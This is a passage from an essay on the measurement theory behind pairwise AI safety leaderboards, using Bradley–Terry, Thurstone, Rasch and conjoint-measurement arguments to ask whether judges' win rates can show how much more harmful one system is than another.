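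Davidson and Marschak prove that strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to a condition that is easier to check. If judges find $a$ worse than $b$ at least half the time, then $a$'s win rate over every system must be at least as high as $b$'s. In a table that lists systems from most to least harmful, win rates must therefore never rise down a column. In the running example, the column for C is 4/5, 2/3, 1/2 (C against itself) and 1/3, so it passes.

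With three systems, strong stochastic transitivity also guarantees that suitable scores exist. With four systems it doesn't, because two gaps can now overlap without sharing an end, as the gap from A to C overlaps the gap from B to D. The quadruple condition covers such cases:

$$\text{if } P(a,b) \geq P(c,d), \quad \text{then } P(a,c) \geq P(b,d)$$

The condition follows from the formula for scores by algebra. If $f(a) - f(b) \geq f(c) - f(d)$, rearranging gives $f(a) - f(c) \geq f(b) - f(d)$. In the running example, A's win rate over B equals C's win rate over D, so the condition requires A's win rate over C to equal B's win rate over D, and both are 4/5.

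Here is a table that fails:

| | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| **B** | 35% | – | 66% | 75% |
| **C** | 20% | 34% | – | 70% |
| **D** | 10% | 25% | 30% | – |

Every column falls from top to bottom, so strong stochastic transitivity holds. But no scores can represent these win rates as gaps. The gap from A to C is A–B plus B–C, and the gap from B to D is B–C plus C–D. Both include B–C, so the one with the larger remaining step should be larger. C–D has a higher win rate than A–B (70% against 65%), so B–D should be the larger gap, but the judges gave A–C the higher win rate (80% against 75%).

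Even if win rates satisfy the quadruple condition, a finite list of items may have no scores that fit them. Scott's conditions also apply here if we treat each comparison of two win rates as a judgement about which of two score gaps is larger, and linear programming can again check them all at once. Observed win rates contain sampling error, so a statistical test is needed to distinguish real violations from those due to chance.

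### When the order of the win rates fixes the spacing

If scores do exist, the order of the win rates in the running example determines them up to the choice of zero and unit. A over B, B over C and C over D all have win rates of 2/3, so the three steps are equal and the scores can be written as 3, 2, 1 and 0. This does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula or any other curve.

It does depend on three win rates being exactly equal, which almost never happens outside an invented example. Suppose instead that the win rates were 66% for A over B, 67% for B over C and 68% for C over D, and that those for A over C, B over D and A over D were higher still, in that order. Steps of 1, 1.01 and 1.02 would fit the order of all six win rates, but so would steps of 1, 10 and 10.5. If the evaluator knows only that higher win rates go with larger gaps, the gap between B and C could be 1% larger than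 the gap between A and B, or ten times as large. Only an oddly shaped curve would turn steps of 1 and 10 into win rates of 66% and 67%, but nothing assumed so far rules it out.

A sufficiently rich set of systems would remove this freedom. The economist Gerard Debreu proved a theorem of this kind, published in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). As Davidson and Marschak report it, suitable scores exist if the set satisfies the quadruple condition and two further conditions. One is solvability:

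$$\text{if } P(b,a) \leq q \leq P(c,a), \quad \text{the set contains some } d \text{ with } P(d,a) = q$$

The other condition is technical and requires the win rate of $x$ over $z$ to vary continuously with the win rates of $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$. The resulting scores are unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so they form an interval scale. Davidson and Marschak prove a similar result with different richness conditions, one of which requires every pair of systems $a$ and $b$ to have a midpoint, meaning a system $c$ for which $P(a,c) = P(c,b)$.

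Solvability requires that if two systems have win rates of 60% and 90% over A, the set also contains a system for every win rate in between, such as 75% and 75.1%. No leaderboard has that many systems. Bets come closer because an experimenter can change the stakes by a cent, and Davidson and Marschak thought money bets were plausibly continuous enough. They treated the bets in their experiment as a sample from the set of all such bets. If the sample passed the tests, they would infer with some confidence that the whole set satisfied the conditions, and the theorem would then supply the scores.

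A safety evaluator might argue in the same way that 22 systems are a sample from all the systems that developers could build. This would support the claim that an interval scale exists, but the evaluator still wouldn't know where the 22 systems lie on it. Locating them would require comparisons with systems in the gaps, and here too a graded series of responses looks more practical. If this worked, the evaluator would have an interval scale without assuming a link function, and could then plot win rates against the distances between systems to see the shape of the curve.

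### The multiplication condition

Evaluators who fit a Bradley–Terry model skip all this by assuming the curve at the start. The assumption is testable. Suppes and Zinnes show that strengths reproduce a table of win rates exactly if and only if every three systems satisfy the multiplication condition:

$$P(a,b)\,P(b,c)\,P(c,a) = P(b,a)\,P(c,b)\,P(a,c)$$

Each side of the equation is the probability that three independent verdicts form a cycle, and the condition holds when both directions of the cycle are equally likely. For A, B and C, the left side is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45, and the right side is 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5 = 4/45. In the earlier variant, where A's win rate over C is only two thirds, the two sides are 4/27 and 2/27, so the condition fails. Software would still return strengths for that table, even if they fitted it badly.

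It is easy to see that the condition is necessary, because substituting $v_a/(v_a + v_b)$ and so on makes the two sides identical. To see why it is sufficient, pick one system as a reference, say D, and give it a strength of 1. Give every other system a strength equal to its odds against D:

$$v_b = \frac{P(b,D)}{P(D,b)}$$

These strengths reproduce every win rate that involves D. For two other systems $b$ and $c$, dividing their strengths gives

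$$\frac{v_b}{v_c} = \frac{P(b,D)\,P(D,c)}{P(D,b)\,P(c,D)} = \frac{P(b,c)}{P(c,b)}$$

where the second step is the multiplication condition for $b$, D and $c$, rearranged. The ratio of the strengths therefore equals the odds of $b$ over $c$, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. The choice of D makes no difference except to the unit.

The proof uses only triples that include the reference system, so for 22 systems it is enough to check the equations for 210 of the 1,540 triples. The proof also doesn't require midpoints, continua or equal steps, so the multiplication condition works on a list of any length. However, this condition requires exact equations, while the quadruple condition requires only inequalities. Every table that satisfies the multiplication condition also satisfies the quadruple condition and strong stochastic transitivity, but many tables that satisfy those two have no Bradley–Terry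 strengths.

### Thurstone's curve and its rivals

A quarter of a century before Bradley and Terry, the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, had derived a different curve from an account of what goes on when someone compares two things. He meant it to cover qualitative judgements as well as physical stimuli such as weights. In a Thurstone model, each response makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and the judge picks the response with the larger impression. Thurstone assumed that the impressions follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. In the simplest version, called Case V, they also have the same spread $\sigma$ for every item. If the impressions are independent, the difference between two of them is again normal, with a spread of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so

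$$P(a,b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu_a$ is the average impression that $a$ makes and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Suppes and Zinnes show that the scale type depends on how one treats $\sigma$. If it can change along with the scores, the averages form an interval scale. If the evaluator fixes it, they form a difference scale.

The assumption of equal spread matters a lot. Thurstone's Case III lets each item have its own spread, and Suppes and Zinnes show that win rates can then fail to fix the spacing between items. In their example, three items with averages of 1, 2 and 5 and variances of 1, 2 and 3 produce exactly the same win rates as items with averages of 1, 2 and 6 and variances of about 0.18, 2.82 and 6.07. The second step is three times the first in one case and four times in the other. A system that is usually mild but occasionally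 dreadful may well make more variable impressions than one that is always slightly unpleasant, and Case V cannot represent that difference because it assumes equal spreads.

Makur and Singh describe the general family that includes both models. Each item has a score, each impression adds random noise from a common distribution, and the win rate is $F(w_a - w_b)$ for some fixed curve $F$. They develop a test of whether a set of comparisons fits a chosen $F$.

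How much depends on the choice of curve? Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, answers the question by looking at three items at a time. Any model in the family determines the win rate of A over C from those of A over B and B over C. It converts both win rates into gaps, adds the gaps, and converts the sum back:

$$P(a,c) = F\big(F^{-1}(P(a,b)) + F^{-1}(P(b,c))\big)$$

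Yellott proves that two models allow exactly the same tables of pairwise win rates if and only if stretching or squeezing one model's curve horizontally gives the other's. Bradley–Terry's logistic curve and Thurstone's normal curve are not related in this way, so win rates can in principle distinguish the two models, but in practice the models are very close. If A beats B and B beats C, each with a win rate of 2/3, Bradley–Terry gives a win rate of 80.0% for A over C and Thurstone's Case V gives 80.6%. Over 900 comparisons of A with C, the difference is five verdicts, which chance could easily produce.

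The curves move apart when win rates are lopsided. The next table gives gaps in steps, where one step is the gap that produces a win rate of 2/3. The last column uses the curve implied by a choice model that the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969. Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's own pairwise data very well.

| Win rate | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone Case V | Dawkins |
|---|---|---|---|
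| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 2 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| 8/9 | 3 | 2.83 | 3.71 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

An evaluator who observes a win rate of 99% could therefore report a gap of anywhere from five to ten steps, depending on the curve. This is a good reason to compare extreme systems through intermediate ones, where the three curves nearly agree. The intermediate steps still have to add up, an assumption about the judges that the evaluator should check.

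Yellott also asks which noise distributions can produce a given curve. The double exponential distribution, for which the probability that the noise is below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$, produces the logistic curve and hence the Bradley–Terry model. Other distributions give exactly the same pairwise win rates, though Yellott admits nobody would be tempted to use them. Only normal noise produces the normal curve if the impressions are independent. Choices among three items can distinguish noise distributions that pairwise choices can't, and only the double exponential yields the corresponding model for three-way choices. Yellott conjectured that three-way choices would identify the noise in every case, but his later paper, Yellott (1978), *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*, gives a counterexample that doesn't affect the double exponential result.

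This ambiguity is harmless for pairwise safety scores, because two kinds of noise that produce the same curve also produce the same scores, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The evaluator can't tell from win rates what happens in the judge's mind, but she can fit the scores without knowing.

Yellott offers a principled argument for choosing the logistic curve over the normal one. If someone picks one drink from a tray holding a coffee, a tea and a milk, offering ten identical cups of each instead should not change the probability that they pick coffee. Among models with independent noise, only those with double exponential noise, which produces the logistic curve, guarantee this. With normal noise, the largest of ten impressions varies less than a single impression, so the extra cups would help whichever drink was already the favourite. The principle also seems reasonable for choosing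 the most harmful of several responses. But it concerns choices among more than two options, so an evaluation that shows judges only pairs can't test whether they follow it.

Yellott recounts that Thurstone defined his scale as the spacing of the items that makes impressions normal, and did not claim to have discovered that they are normal. Thurstone also suggested that others try triangular distributions and see whether the fit improved. Part of the spacing on a Thurstone scale is therefore a convention, but whether any spacing gives every item the same normal spread is a question of fact.

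### Four sets of numbers for one table

Suppose that the multiplication condition holds exactly, so there is no doubt about the fit. The scale type is still open. Suppes and Zinnes list six rules that connect scores to the same Bradley–Terry win rates and lead to several different scale types. Four are enough to see the problem:

| Numbers for A, B, C, D | Rule for the win rate of $a$ over $b$ | Scale type | Gap A–B divided by gap C–D |
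|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths: 8, 4, 2, 1 | $x_a/(x_a + x_b)$ | Ratio | 4 |
| Square roots: 2.83, 2, 1.41, 1 | $x_a^k/(x_a^k + x_b^k)$, here with $k = 2$ | Log-interval | 2 |
| Shifted values: 7, 3, 1, 0 | $(x_a + k)/(x_a + x_b + 2k)$, here with $k = 1$ | Interval | 4 |
| Logarithms to base 2: 3, 2, 1, 0 | $1/(1 + 2^{-(x_a - x_b)})$ | Difference | 1 |

Every row reproduces the whole table of win rates. For example, each gives A a win rate of 8/9 over D. The strengths give 8/(8 + 1), and the square roots give the same fraction after the rule squares them. The shifted values give (7 + 1)/(7 + 0 + 2), and the logarithms give 1/(1 + 1/8).

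The log-interval scale in the second row is a new type. Its admissible transformations are $x \to \alpha x^\beta$ with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ positive, so we can change the unit and also raise all the numbers to a power, since $k$ can change to compensate for the power. For example, squaring the numbers in that row and reducing $k$ from 2 to 1 gives back the strengths. If $k$ is fixed at 2, only the unit can change, so the square roots form a ratio scale.

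In the third row, one may multiply the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, as long as $k$ adjusts. For example, 17, 13, 11 and 10 work with $k = -9$. (Suppes and Zinnes state the rule for positive $k$ only, but their uniqueness result needs negative values like this one.)

A table of win rates alone does not determine amounts of harm. On the shifted values, the gap from A to B is four times the gap from C to D, while on the logarithms the two gaps are equal. Both statements are meaningful, because no change of zero or unit alters them. The strengths and the square roots disagree in the same way about ratios. With $k$ fixed at 1, A has exactly twice as much harm as B, and with $k$ fixed at 2 it has 1.41 times as much. Both scales are proper ratio scales, and more comparisons of the same kind could not favour either, since both rules give the same win rate for every pair.

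Suppes and Zinnes conclude that computational convenience is the only objective basis for choosing among these representations, so no single scale type is correct for a Bradley–Terry table. They show that Thurstone's Case V also allows more than one scale type. If we replace the averages with their exponentials, and the difference in the formula with the logarithm of a ratio, Thurstone's difference scale becomes a ratio scale and every win rate stays the same.

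### Are differences only a convenience?

Suppes and Zinnes object to some of the options because they think it unscientific to add a parameter such as $k$ if the data don't need it and it has no obvious psychological meaning. They argue that anyone who accepts one unnecessary parameter has no good reason to refuse three, and they write out a formula with three. Excluding $k$ rules out the square roots and the shifted values but leaves both the strengths and the logarithms, so it doesn't settle the choice between a ratio scale and a difference scale.

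Davidson and Marschak's formula gives a better reason for preferring the logarithms. It requires equal win rates to mean equal gaps and higher win rates to mean larger ones. The shifted values break this rule because judges found B worse than D more often than they found A worse than B, but the gap from B to D is only 3 and the gap from A to B is 4. The strengths have the same gaps, so they fail too. The square roots fail because they assign three different gaps to the three pairs with a win rate of 2/3. Only the logarithms follow the rule, so logarithms such as Elo scores are the numbers to subtract if the gap between two systems is to have a meaning that win rates support.

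This argument assumes that the evaluator wants to subtract scores. Suppes and Zinnes point out that the evaluator could equally well require higher win rates to go with larger ratios, and then the strengths pass the test. In their view, no table of win rates gives an intrinsic reason to prefer differences to ratios. Even mass allows this choice. A physicist could replace every mass $m$ with $e^m$, so that putting two objects in one pan multiplies their values, and the new values would still agree with every weighing. Ordinary masses are more useful because they fit simply into many other physical laws. Harmfulness has no comparable set of laws to make one version more useful than the other.

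Win rates can't show whether a judge compares items by differences or by ratios. Thurstone's account of noisy impressions may seem to favour differences, because it adds noise to each score and compares the results, but one of Yellott's proofs contains a version that works with ratios. In that version, the judge's impression of each item is its strength divided by a random positive number drawn from an exponential distribution, and she picks the item with the larger result. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction and changes none of her choices, so both descriptions give the same win rates.

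Suppes and Zinnes ask for strong psychological arguments before anyone adds a parameter. The consistency of the judges may, however, supply such an argument for restoring $k$. Suppose that a second panel agrees that the same four systems are evenly spaced but makes fewer random errors. It finds each system worse than the next in 4/5 of comparisons, where the first panel did so in 2/3. The Bradley–Terry strengths are then 64, 16, 4 and 1, so A has four times the strength of B instead of twice. In logarithms to base 2, the scores are 6, 4, 2 and 0. Every gap is double what it was for the first panel, but the gaps are still equal.

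If the panels really differ only in their rate of random error, the change from "twice" to "four times" reflects the judges and not the systems. In that case, $k$ measures how sharply a panel discriminates between systems. Once $k$ is free to vary, the strengths form only a log-interval scale, and their logarithms form an interval scale. An evaluator could still say that A is as far above B as C is above D, because both panels support that claim, but not that A is twice as harmful as B, because that ratio would change with the care the judges took.

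## Does how often a system is judged worse show how much worse it is?

A panel that makes fewer errors produces larger gaps between the same systems, so the size of an Elo gap depends partly on how often judges slip. Anyone who reads these gaps as gaps in harm is using the judges' inconsistency as a measuring stick. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Every response has some amount of harmfulness, and the judge's impression of it varies around that amount.
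2. The judge picks the response that makes the larger impression.
3. The variation, or noise, follows the same pattern whichever two responses she compares.

If these assumptions are true, the win rate depends only on the gap between the two amounts of harm and always rises with it, as in Thurstone's Case V. Different gaps then always give different win rates, so equal win rates imply equal gaps in harm.

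Any doubts must therefore be about the premises. The first is that harmfulness comes in amounts and that judges' impressions of it are accurate on average. The third is the equal-noise assumption. The argument covers only single responses, so an evaluator who scores whole systems has to extend it to verdicts on many prompts.

### The equal-noise assumption

Fechner's method for measuring sensation was an early version of this argument. In the statistical form that Luce and Suppes describe, the experimenter finds a sound that listeners call louder than the starting sound at a fixed rate, say 75% of the time, then a third sound that they call louder than the second equally often, and so on. Fechner took the number of steps between two sounds as the difference in sensation between them, still without evidence that the steps were equal.

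Weights show why that matters. According to Weber's law, the smallest increase people can notice is a fixed percentage of the starting amount. (Luce and Suppes say that the law is roughly right for the loudness of white noise but wrong for pure tones.) Suppose the percentage for weights is 5%. People then find 105 grams heavier than 100 grams as often as they find 1,050 grams heavier than 1,000 grams. Fechner would treat these as equal steps in felt heaviness and conclude that felt heaviness grows with the logarithm of weight. But perhaps felt heaviness grows in proportion to weight, and so does the noise in people's judgements. The second difference would then feel ten times as large as the first, but people would notice both equally often, so the two accounts predict the same win rates.

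An experimenter studying judgements of weight can weigh the objects and find that one pair differs by 5 grams and another by 50. Evaluators have no such instrument for harm. If judges' impressions become less precise as responses become more dangerous, the same win rate will correspond to a larger difference in harm among dangerous systems than among mild ones, and the win rates alone may not show this.

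Thurstone's Case III lets the noise differ from item to item, but evidence from hearing and similar senses suggests that an item's noise also depends on which other items might have been presented. Luce and Suppes describe experiments in which people had to identify which of several signals they had heard or otherwise sensed. The estimated noise for each signal roughly tripled as the set grew from two signals to about seven, then stayed level. If noise tripled in the same way in pairwise comparisons, and was normally distributed, a gap that had produced a 90% win rate would produce one of about 67%.

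Noise that differs between kinds of harm would distort the ratios between score gaps, even though tripling all the noise would leave them unchanged. Suppose that two insults differ by one unit of harm, and so do two sets of instructions for making a poison. Judges can easily tell which insult is worse, so the noise in that comparison has a standard deviation of 1 unit. Few of them know any chemistry, so the noise in the other comparison has a standard deviation of 3 units. With normal noise, the win rates are 84% and 63%, which correspond to Elo gaps of 290 and 93 points. An evaluator who trusted the scores would report that the insults were about three times as far apart in harm as the poison instructions.

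### Three sources of variation

Thurstone's story is about impressions that change from one occasion to the next. Safety evaluations pool verdicts from many judges on many prompts, and these can vary even if no individual impression ever changes. Suppose that X is judged more harmful than Y in 75% of comparisons, a lead of 191 Elo points. That figure could come about in at least three ways:

| Source of variation | How X reaches 75% | If the same judges repeated the same comparisons |
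|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent judges | Every judge has a 75% chance of finding X worse on every prompt | Many verdicts would change |
| Disagreement between judges | Three quarters of the judges find X worse on every prompt, and the rest find Y worse on every prompt | No verdict would change |
| Differences between prompts | All the judges find X worse on the same three quarters of the prompts, and Y worse on the others | No verdict would change |

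A Bradley–Terry fit gives the same score in all three cases, but only the first matches the argument from noisy impressions. In the second, the score measures how many people hold an opinion, like a vote share. A candidate can win 75% of the vote even if everyone who voted for her thinks she is only slightly better than her opponent.

Disagreement between judges sometimes reflects a small gap, because they are more likely to disagree about two responses that are close in harm. But judges also disagree when they care about different things. Half of a panel might find a racist joke far worse than a guide to picking locks, while the other half finds the guide far worse. The win rate would then be 50% and the Elo gap zero, even though nobody on the panel thinks the two responses are equally harmful.

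Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 decided for themselves what "harmful" meant, so the win rates reflected differences in how they understood the word as well as their mistakes. DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, contains safety ratings of the same 350 chatbot conversations by more than a hundred people, collected so that researchers could compare raters from different backgrounds. The raters judged conversations one at a time rather than in pairs, but an evaluator needs every judge to rate every item, as they did, to tell disagreement between judges from differences between prompts.

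Measuring a judge's own inconsistency also requires asking the judge the same question more than once. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, a 1979 article on mental tests, Perline, Wright and Wainer dismiss this as impossible because a person's answers to a repeated question are not independent. An AI judge that starts each comparison afresh doesn't remember its earlier answers as a person does, so an evaluator can measure its inconsistency this way.

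### Frequent harm and severe harm

Differences between prompts are the most serious problem, because they can make the less harmful system look worse. Suppose two systems, X and Y, answer 100 prompts. On 99 of them, X does 1 unit of harm and Y does none. On the last, Y does 1,000 units and X does none. A judge who makes no mistakes finds X more harmful on 99% of the prompts, which puts X 400 × log₁₀ 99, or about 798, Elo points above Y in harmfulness. But X has done 99 units of harm in total and Y has done 1,000, about ten times as much.

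System Z behaves like Y except that its one bad response does only 1 unit of harm. X is also judged worse than Z 99% of the time, so Y and Z both score 798 points below X. But X does 98 units more total harm than Z and 901 units less than Y. Equal rates of being judged worse therefore don't imply equal differences in harm, and the scores wrongly rank X as more harmful than Y.

Subtracting Y's harm from X's on each prompt gives +1 on 99 prompts and −1,000 on the other. If there are no ties, a win rate above one half means the median difference is positive. Which system does more total harm depends on the mean difference, which is about −9. Under Thurstone's normal curve the median and the mean are the same, so a system that is worse on most prompts is also worse on average. Where a few disasters account for most of the harm, the median and the mean can have opposite signs.

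The score also fails to reflect severity. X's lead would stay at 798 points if Y's disaster became a thousand times worse, but would fall to 676 if Y did slightly worse than X on one more prompt.

A judge who read all 200 responses before giving a single verdict would choose Y as the worse system. Evaluators rarely ask for such verdicts because each one takes a lot of reading and yields only one comparison. The 99% figure correctly measures the chance that X gives the worse response to a prompt drawn at random from the set. That chance might matter most to someone choosing a system for everyday use, but it would not matter most to a regulator worried about catastrophes.

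### The Rasch paradox

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether errors can reveal distances, mostly in connection with mental tests. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed in 1960 that the chance of a person answering a test question correctly depends on the gap between the person's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $\beta$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

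Rasch's model uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model, but it compares a person with a question instead of comparing two items. *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling* reports that David Andrich derived a formal equivalence in 1978 between Rasch's model and Thurstone's Case V with a logistic curve, but then re-examines the basis for that equivalence.

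Michell (2008) argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* that if testers removed all error, everyone would answer a question correctly if their ability was at least equal to its difficulty, and incorrectly otherwise. Such data would put people and questions in order but contain no information about the distances between them. Better observations would therefore turn an interval scale into an ordinal one, whereas in other sciences they make measurements more precise. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star only when looking through haze. If the planets vanished when the haze cleared, she would conclude that the haze had produced them.

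The same thing happens with pairwise judgements. The judge who never changed her mind about A, B, C and D gave us only their order, while the panel whose members disagreed gave us equal steps of 120 points.

With AI judges, Michell's thought experiment can be carried out by changing a setting called temperature. A language model that answers with one of two labels picks between them at random, and on any given prompt the log odds of one label over the other equal a fixed number divided by the temperature. Halving the temperature squares the odds. Odds of 2 to 1, for example, become 4 to 1, which doubles the Elo gap from 120 points to 241. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the more likely label. If an evaluator uses a single judge model at temperature zero, all the variation in her win rates comes from differences between prompts, and her Elo gaps show only how often one system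 is worse, not how much worse it is.

The psychometricians Sijtsma and Emons (2013), in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that people see one only because they confuse formal models, ideas about what happens when people answer questions, and the data people produce. They were replying to Stephen Humphry, who held that the paradox can occur if the measurement procedure is precise enough. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, replied to both Humphry and Sijtsma and Emons, maintaining that the paradox is real.

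Sijtsma and Emons are right that the formal model needs separate treatment. A judge who never errs lies outside the Bradley–Terry model because no finite scores fit her. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 4 to 1 for B over C, the second gap is twice the first in Elo points. If the judges become ten times as precise, the odds become 1,024 to 1 and about a million to 1, and the second gap is still exactly twice the first. But in 900 comparisons of each pair, the evaluator should expect about one upset between A and B and none between B and C, which is too few to work out the ratio even though the judges still err.

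I doubt that the paradox shows, by itself, that the distances are unreal.

An evaluator who uses judges' errors to infer how much worse one system is than another needs assurance that the judgements are equally noisy in every comparison. A pan balance in a draught shows why. In still air the heavier object always sinks, so the balance gives only an order. If the draught jostles the pans at random, the lighter object sometimes sinks, and it does so more often when the weights are close. An experimenter could work out differences in weight from these errors if she knew that the draught was equally strong in every weighing, which she could check by weighing objects of known mass. The evaluator has no systems of known harmfulness with which to check the judges' noise.

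### Measuring without noise

Michell accepts that psychological attributes might be quantities, but he objects to psychologists assuming they are without looking for evidence. He wants evidence from conjoint measurement, a theory that R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. The theory applies when two factors jointly determine a third thing that people can put in order, and it doesn't require them to make errors in the ordering.

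Suppose that an evaluator writes nine responses to the same dangerous request. They combine three levels of practical detail with three levels of encouragement to go ahead. A judge ranks them from 1 (least harmful) to 9 (most harmful):

| | No encouragement | Mild encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Little detail** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Some detail** | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| **Full detail** | 6 | 7 | 9 |

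More detail or more encouragement always makes a response worse. Can we give each level of detail and each level of encouragement a score so that adding each response's two scores puts the nine responses in this order?

This ranking, in which a higher number means more harm, cannot be produced by adding one amount of harm for detail and another for encouragement. Little detail with mild encouragement (3) ranks above some detail with no encouragement (2), so going from no encouragement to mild must add more harm than going from little detail to some. Some detail with strong encouragement (8) ranks above full detail with mild encouragement (7), so going from mild encouragement to strong must add more than going from some detail to full. Together, these imply that going from no encouragement to strong adds more than going from little detail to full. Little detail with strong encouragement should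 then rank above full detail with no encouragement, but it ranks below it (5 against 6).

The condition that this ranking violates is double cancellation. For levels $a$, $b$, $c$ of one factor and $x$, $y$, $z$ of the other, it requires that

$$\text{if } (a,y) \succsim (b,x) \text{ and } (b,z) \succsim (c,y), \quad \text{then } (a,z) \succsim (c,x)$$

If this and the other conditions hold, including versions of solvability and the Archimedean condition, each factor has an interval scale, and the two scales share a unit. The evaluator can then use one factor to measure the other. She starts with a response that has little detail and finds how much added detail makes it exactly as much worse as mild encouragement would. From that new level of detail, she finds the next increase that does the same. The two increases count as equal because both match the same step in encouragement.

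This lets an evaluator avoid the paradox, because a perfectly consistent judge could supply the whole ranking. The choice between differences and ratios is still a matter of convention, as it is with win rates.

A table of win rates has the same layout, with systems in the rows and their rivals in the columns. Michell shows which comparisons within such a table can provide evidence of more than order. If A is more harmful than B, and C is more harmful than D, then order alone implies that A's win rate over D should be higher than B's win rate over C. Order does not determine whether A's win rate over C should be higher than B's over D, because A faces the more harmful rival. Michell calculates that order determines the result of half of all such comparisons for a continuous quantity, so only the other half can test whether the attribute is such a quantity.

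### Does a good fit answer the objection?

Perline and colleagues defended the Rasch model by arguing that it is a form of conjoint measurement that tolerates error. The log odds of a correct answer are the sum of one number for the person and one for the question, as conjoint measurement requires. They tested this on two data sets. One recorded nine yes-or-no facts about each of 490 released American prisoners, such as whether they had a history of drug use. The other was Rasch's own intelligence-test data from Danish military recruits.

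Perline and colleagues grouped people by total score and checked double cancellation in every three-by-three block of the resulting tables. Among the blocks that provided a real test, it failed in 24% for the prisoners and 11% for the recruits. Their baseline, an earlier study of loudness, had failure rates between 0.2% and 2.6%. Several groups had fewer than 50 people, so some of the failures must be due to chance, and they could not attach a significance level to the rates.

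Their counting method supports Michell's point about which comparisons matter. Double cancellation can be tested in two directions across a table, and in one of them it follows almost automatically if the rows and columns are in order. In that direction, the prisoners' data violated it in only 3 of 4,558 testable blocks. Pooling the two directions would have cut the failure rate from 24% to 9%.

The usual checks did not reveal the problem. The overall fit statistic for the prisoners was 0.91, where the model predicts 1, and Perline and colleagues called that fit "really too good". The Rasch scores also had correlations of 0.997 for people and 0.985 for questions with scores from a program that searched for the best additive fit without assuming a logistic curve. Only a closer test showed that six of the nine questions behaved differently for people with high and low scores. A leaderboard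 whose scores barely change when the evaluator switches to another statistical model may have the same problem.

Some advocates of the Rasch model claim that it is the only method of transforming ordinal data that accords with conjoint measurement (*Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?*). Perline and colleagues argue instead that conjoint measurement theory does not specify which transformation to use, and that the normal curve also gives an additive model.

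Andrew Kyngdon rejected the claim that the Rasch model is a form of conjoint measurement. According to a reply to him, *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), he argued that the model does not turn observed relations between things into relations between numbers, which measurement theory requires. The reply concedes that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce conjoint measurement, but holds that it could in principle, depending on what one accepts as an observed relation.

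For pairwise safety scores, the answer depends on why judgements vary. If the judge is inconsistent, nobody directly observes the chance that they will find X worse. If a consistent judge compares X and Y on a fixed list of 100 prompts, the win rate is a plain count, and Kyngdon's objection loses much of its force. But the count ignores how severe each harm is, so X is scored as worse if it does slightly more harm than Y on 99 prompts, even if Y causes a disaster on the other one.

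In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) offer a different defence. They argue that models of this kind test the predictions of a hypothesis, that a quantity exists and causes people's answers, rather than try to construct a scale from observations. An evaluator could likewise suppose that each system has a real amount of harmfulness, which explains the verdicts. Borsboom and Mellenbergh admit that no test can isolate the assumption that the attribute is a quantity, since a model might equally fail because it uses the wrong curve or because a second attribute affects the answers. But they point out that scientific hypotheses in general can be tested only in groups, and that researchers often do reject these models.

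They also deny that double cancellation is essential to measurement. One question can be harder than another for clever people but easier for everyone else, perhaps because clever people look for a more complicated answer than the tester intended. The table would then fail double cancellation even if ability were a quantity. Something similar could happen with harm if chemists spotted a flaw in a recipe that frightened other judges. Failing double cancellation therefore means that the evaluator's additive model is wrong, but it does not prove that harmfulness is not a quantity.

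This defence answers the charge of never testing anything better than it justifies interval scales. Michell replies that a good fit proves little when testers discard the questions that fit badly, as they commonly do, because discarding enough questions will make almost any model fit. Van der Linden (1993) argues in *Measurement scale in the Rasch model* that, even if testers kept every question, one could stretch the ability scale in any way that preserves order and change the formula to match, without changing the fit. He concludes that the scale is only ordinal.

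The win rates of the four example systems fit many sets of numbers, and someone who believes in real amounts of harm has to say which set is right. Two candidates could hardly be further apart:

| System | Harm, if judges respond to differences | Harm, if judges respond to ratios |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1,000 |
| B | 3 | 100 |
| C | 2 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, each extra unit of harm doubles the odds that judges find a system worse. In the second, each tenfold increase in harm doubles those odds. Both cases give the same win rates and 120-point steps as before. Replacing B with C would remove 1 unit of harm in the first case and 90 in the second. Replacing A with B would remove 1 unit in the first case and 900 in the second.

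Michell thinks that only a theory of the attribute could decide such questions. Psychologists would have to say what makes one problem demand exactly twice as much ability as another, and he sees no sign that they can. Harm may be easier, because some of its consequences can be counted. If A's phishing messages cost their victims twice as much money as B's, "twice" has a meaning that doesn't depend on the judges. But an evaluator would have to add up the losses to find this out, because the win rates would look the same whether judges were responding to differences in the money lost or to ratios.

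## Do judgements of AI systems form a consistent order?

Judges who respond to differences in harm and judges who respond to ratios would at least agree on the order of A, B, C and D. Fitting any score assumes such an order, because numbers always have one, but the judges' verdicts may not be consistent enough to give one. If judges find X worse than Y, Y worse than Z, and Z worse than X, the verdicts form a cycle, and not even an ordinal scale is justified for these three systems.

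Carelessness can cause cycles, but careful judging can cause them too, in at least three ways.

### Cycles without mistakes

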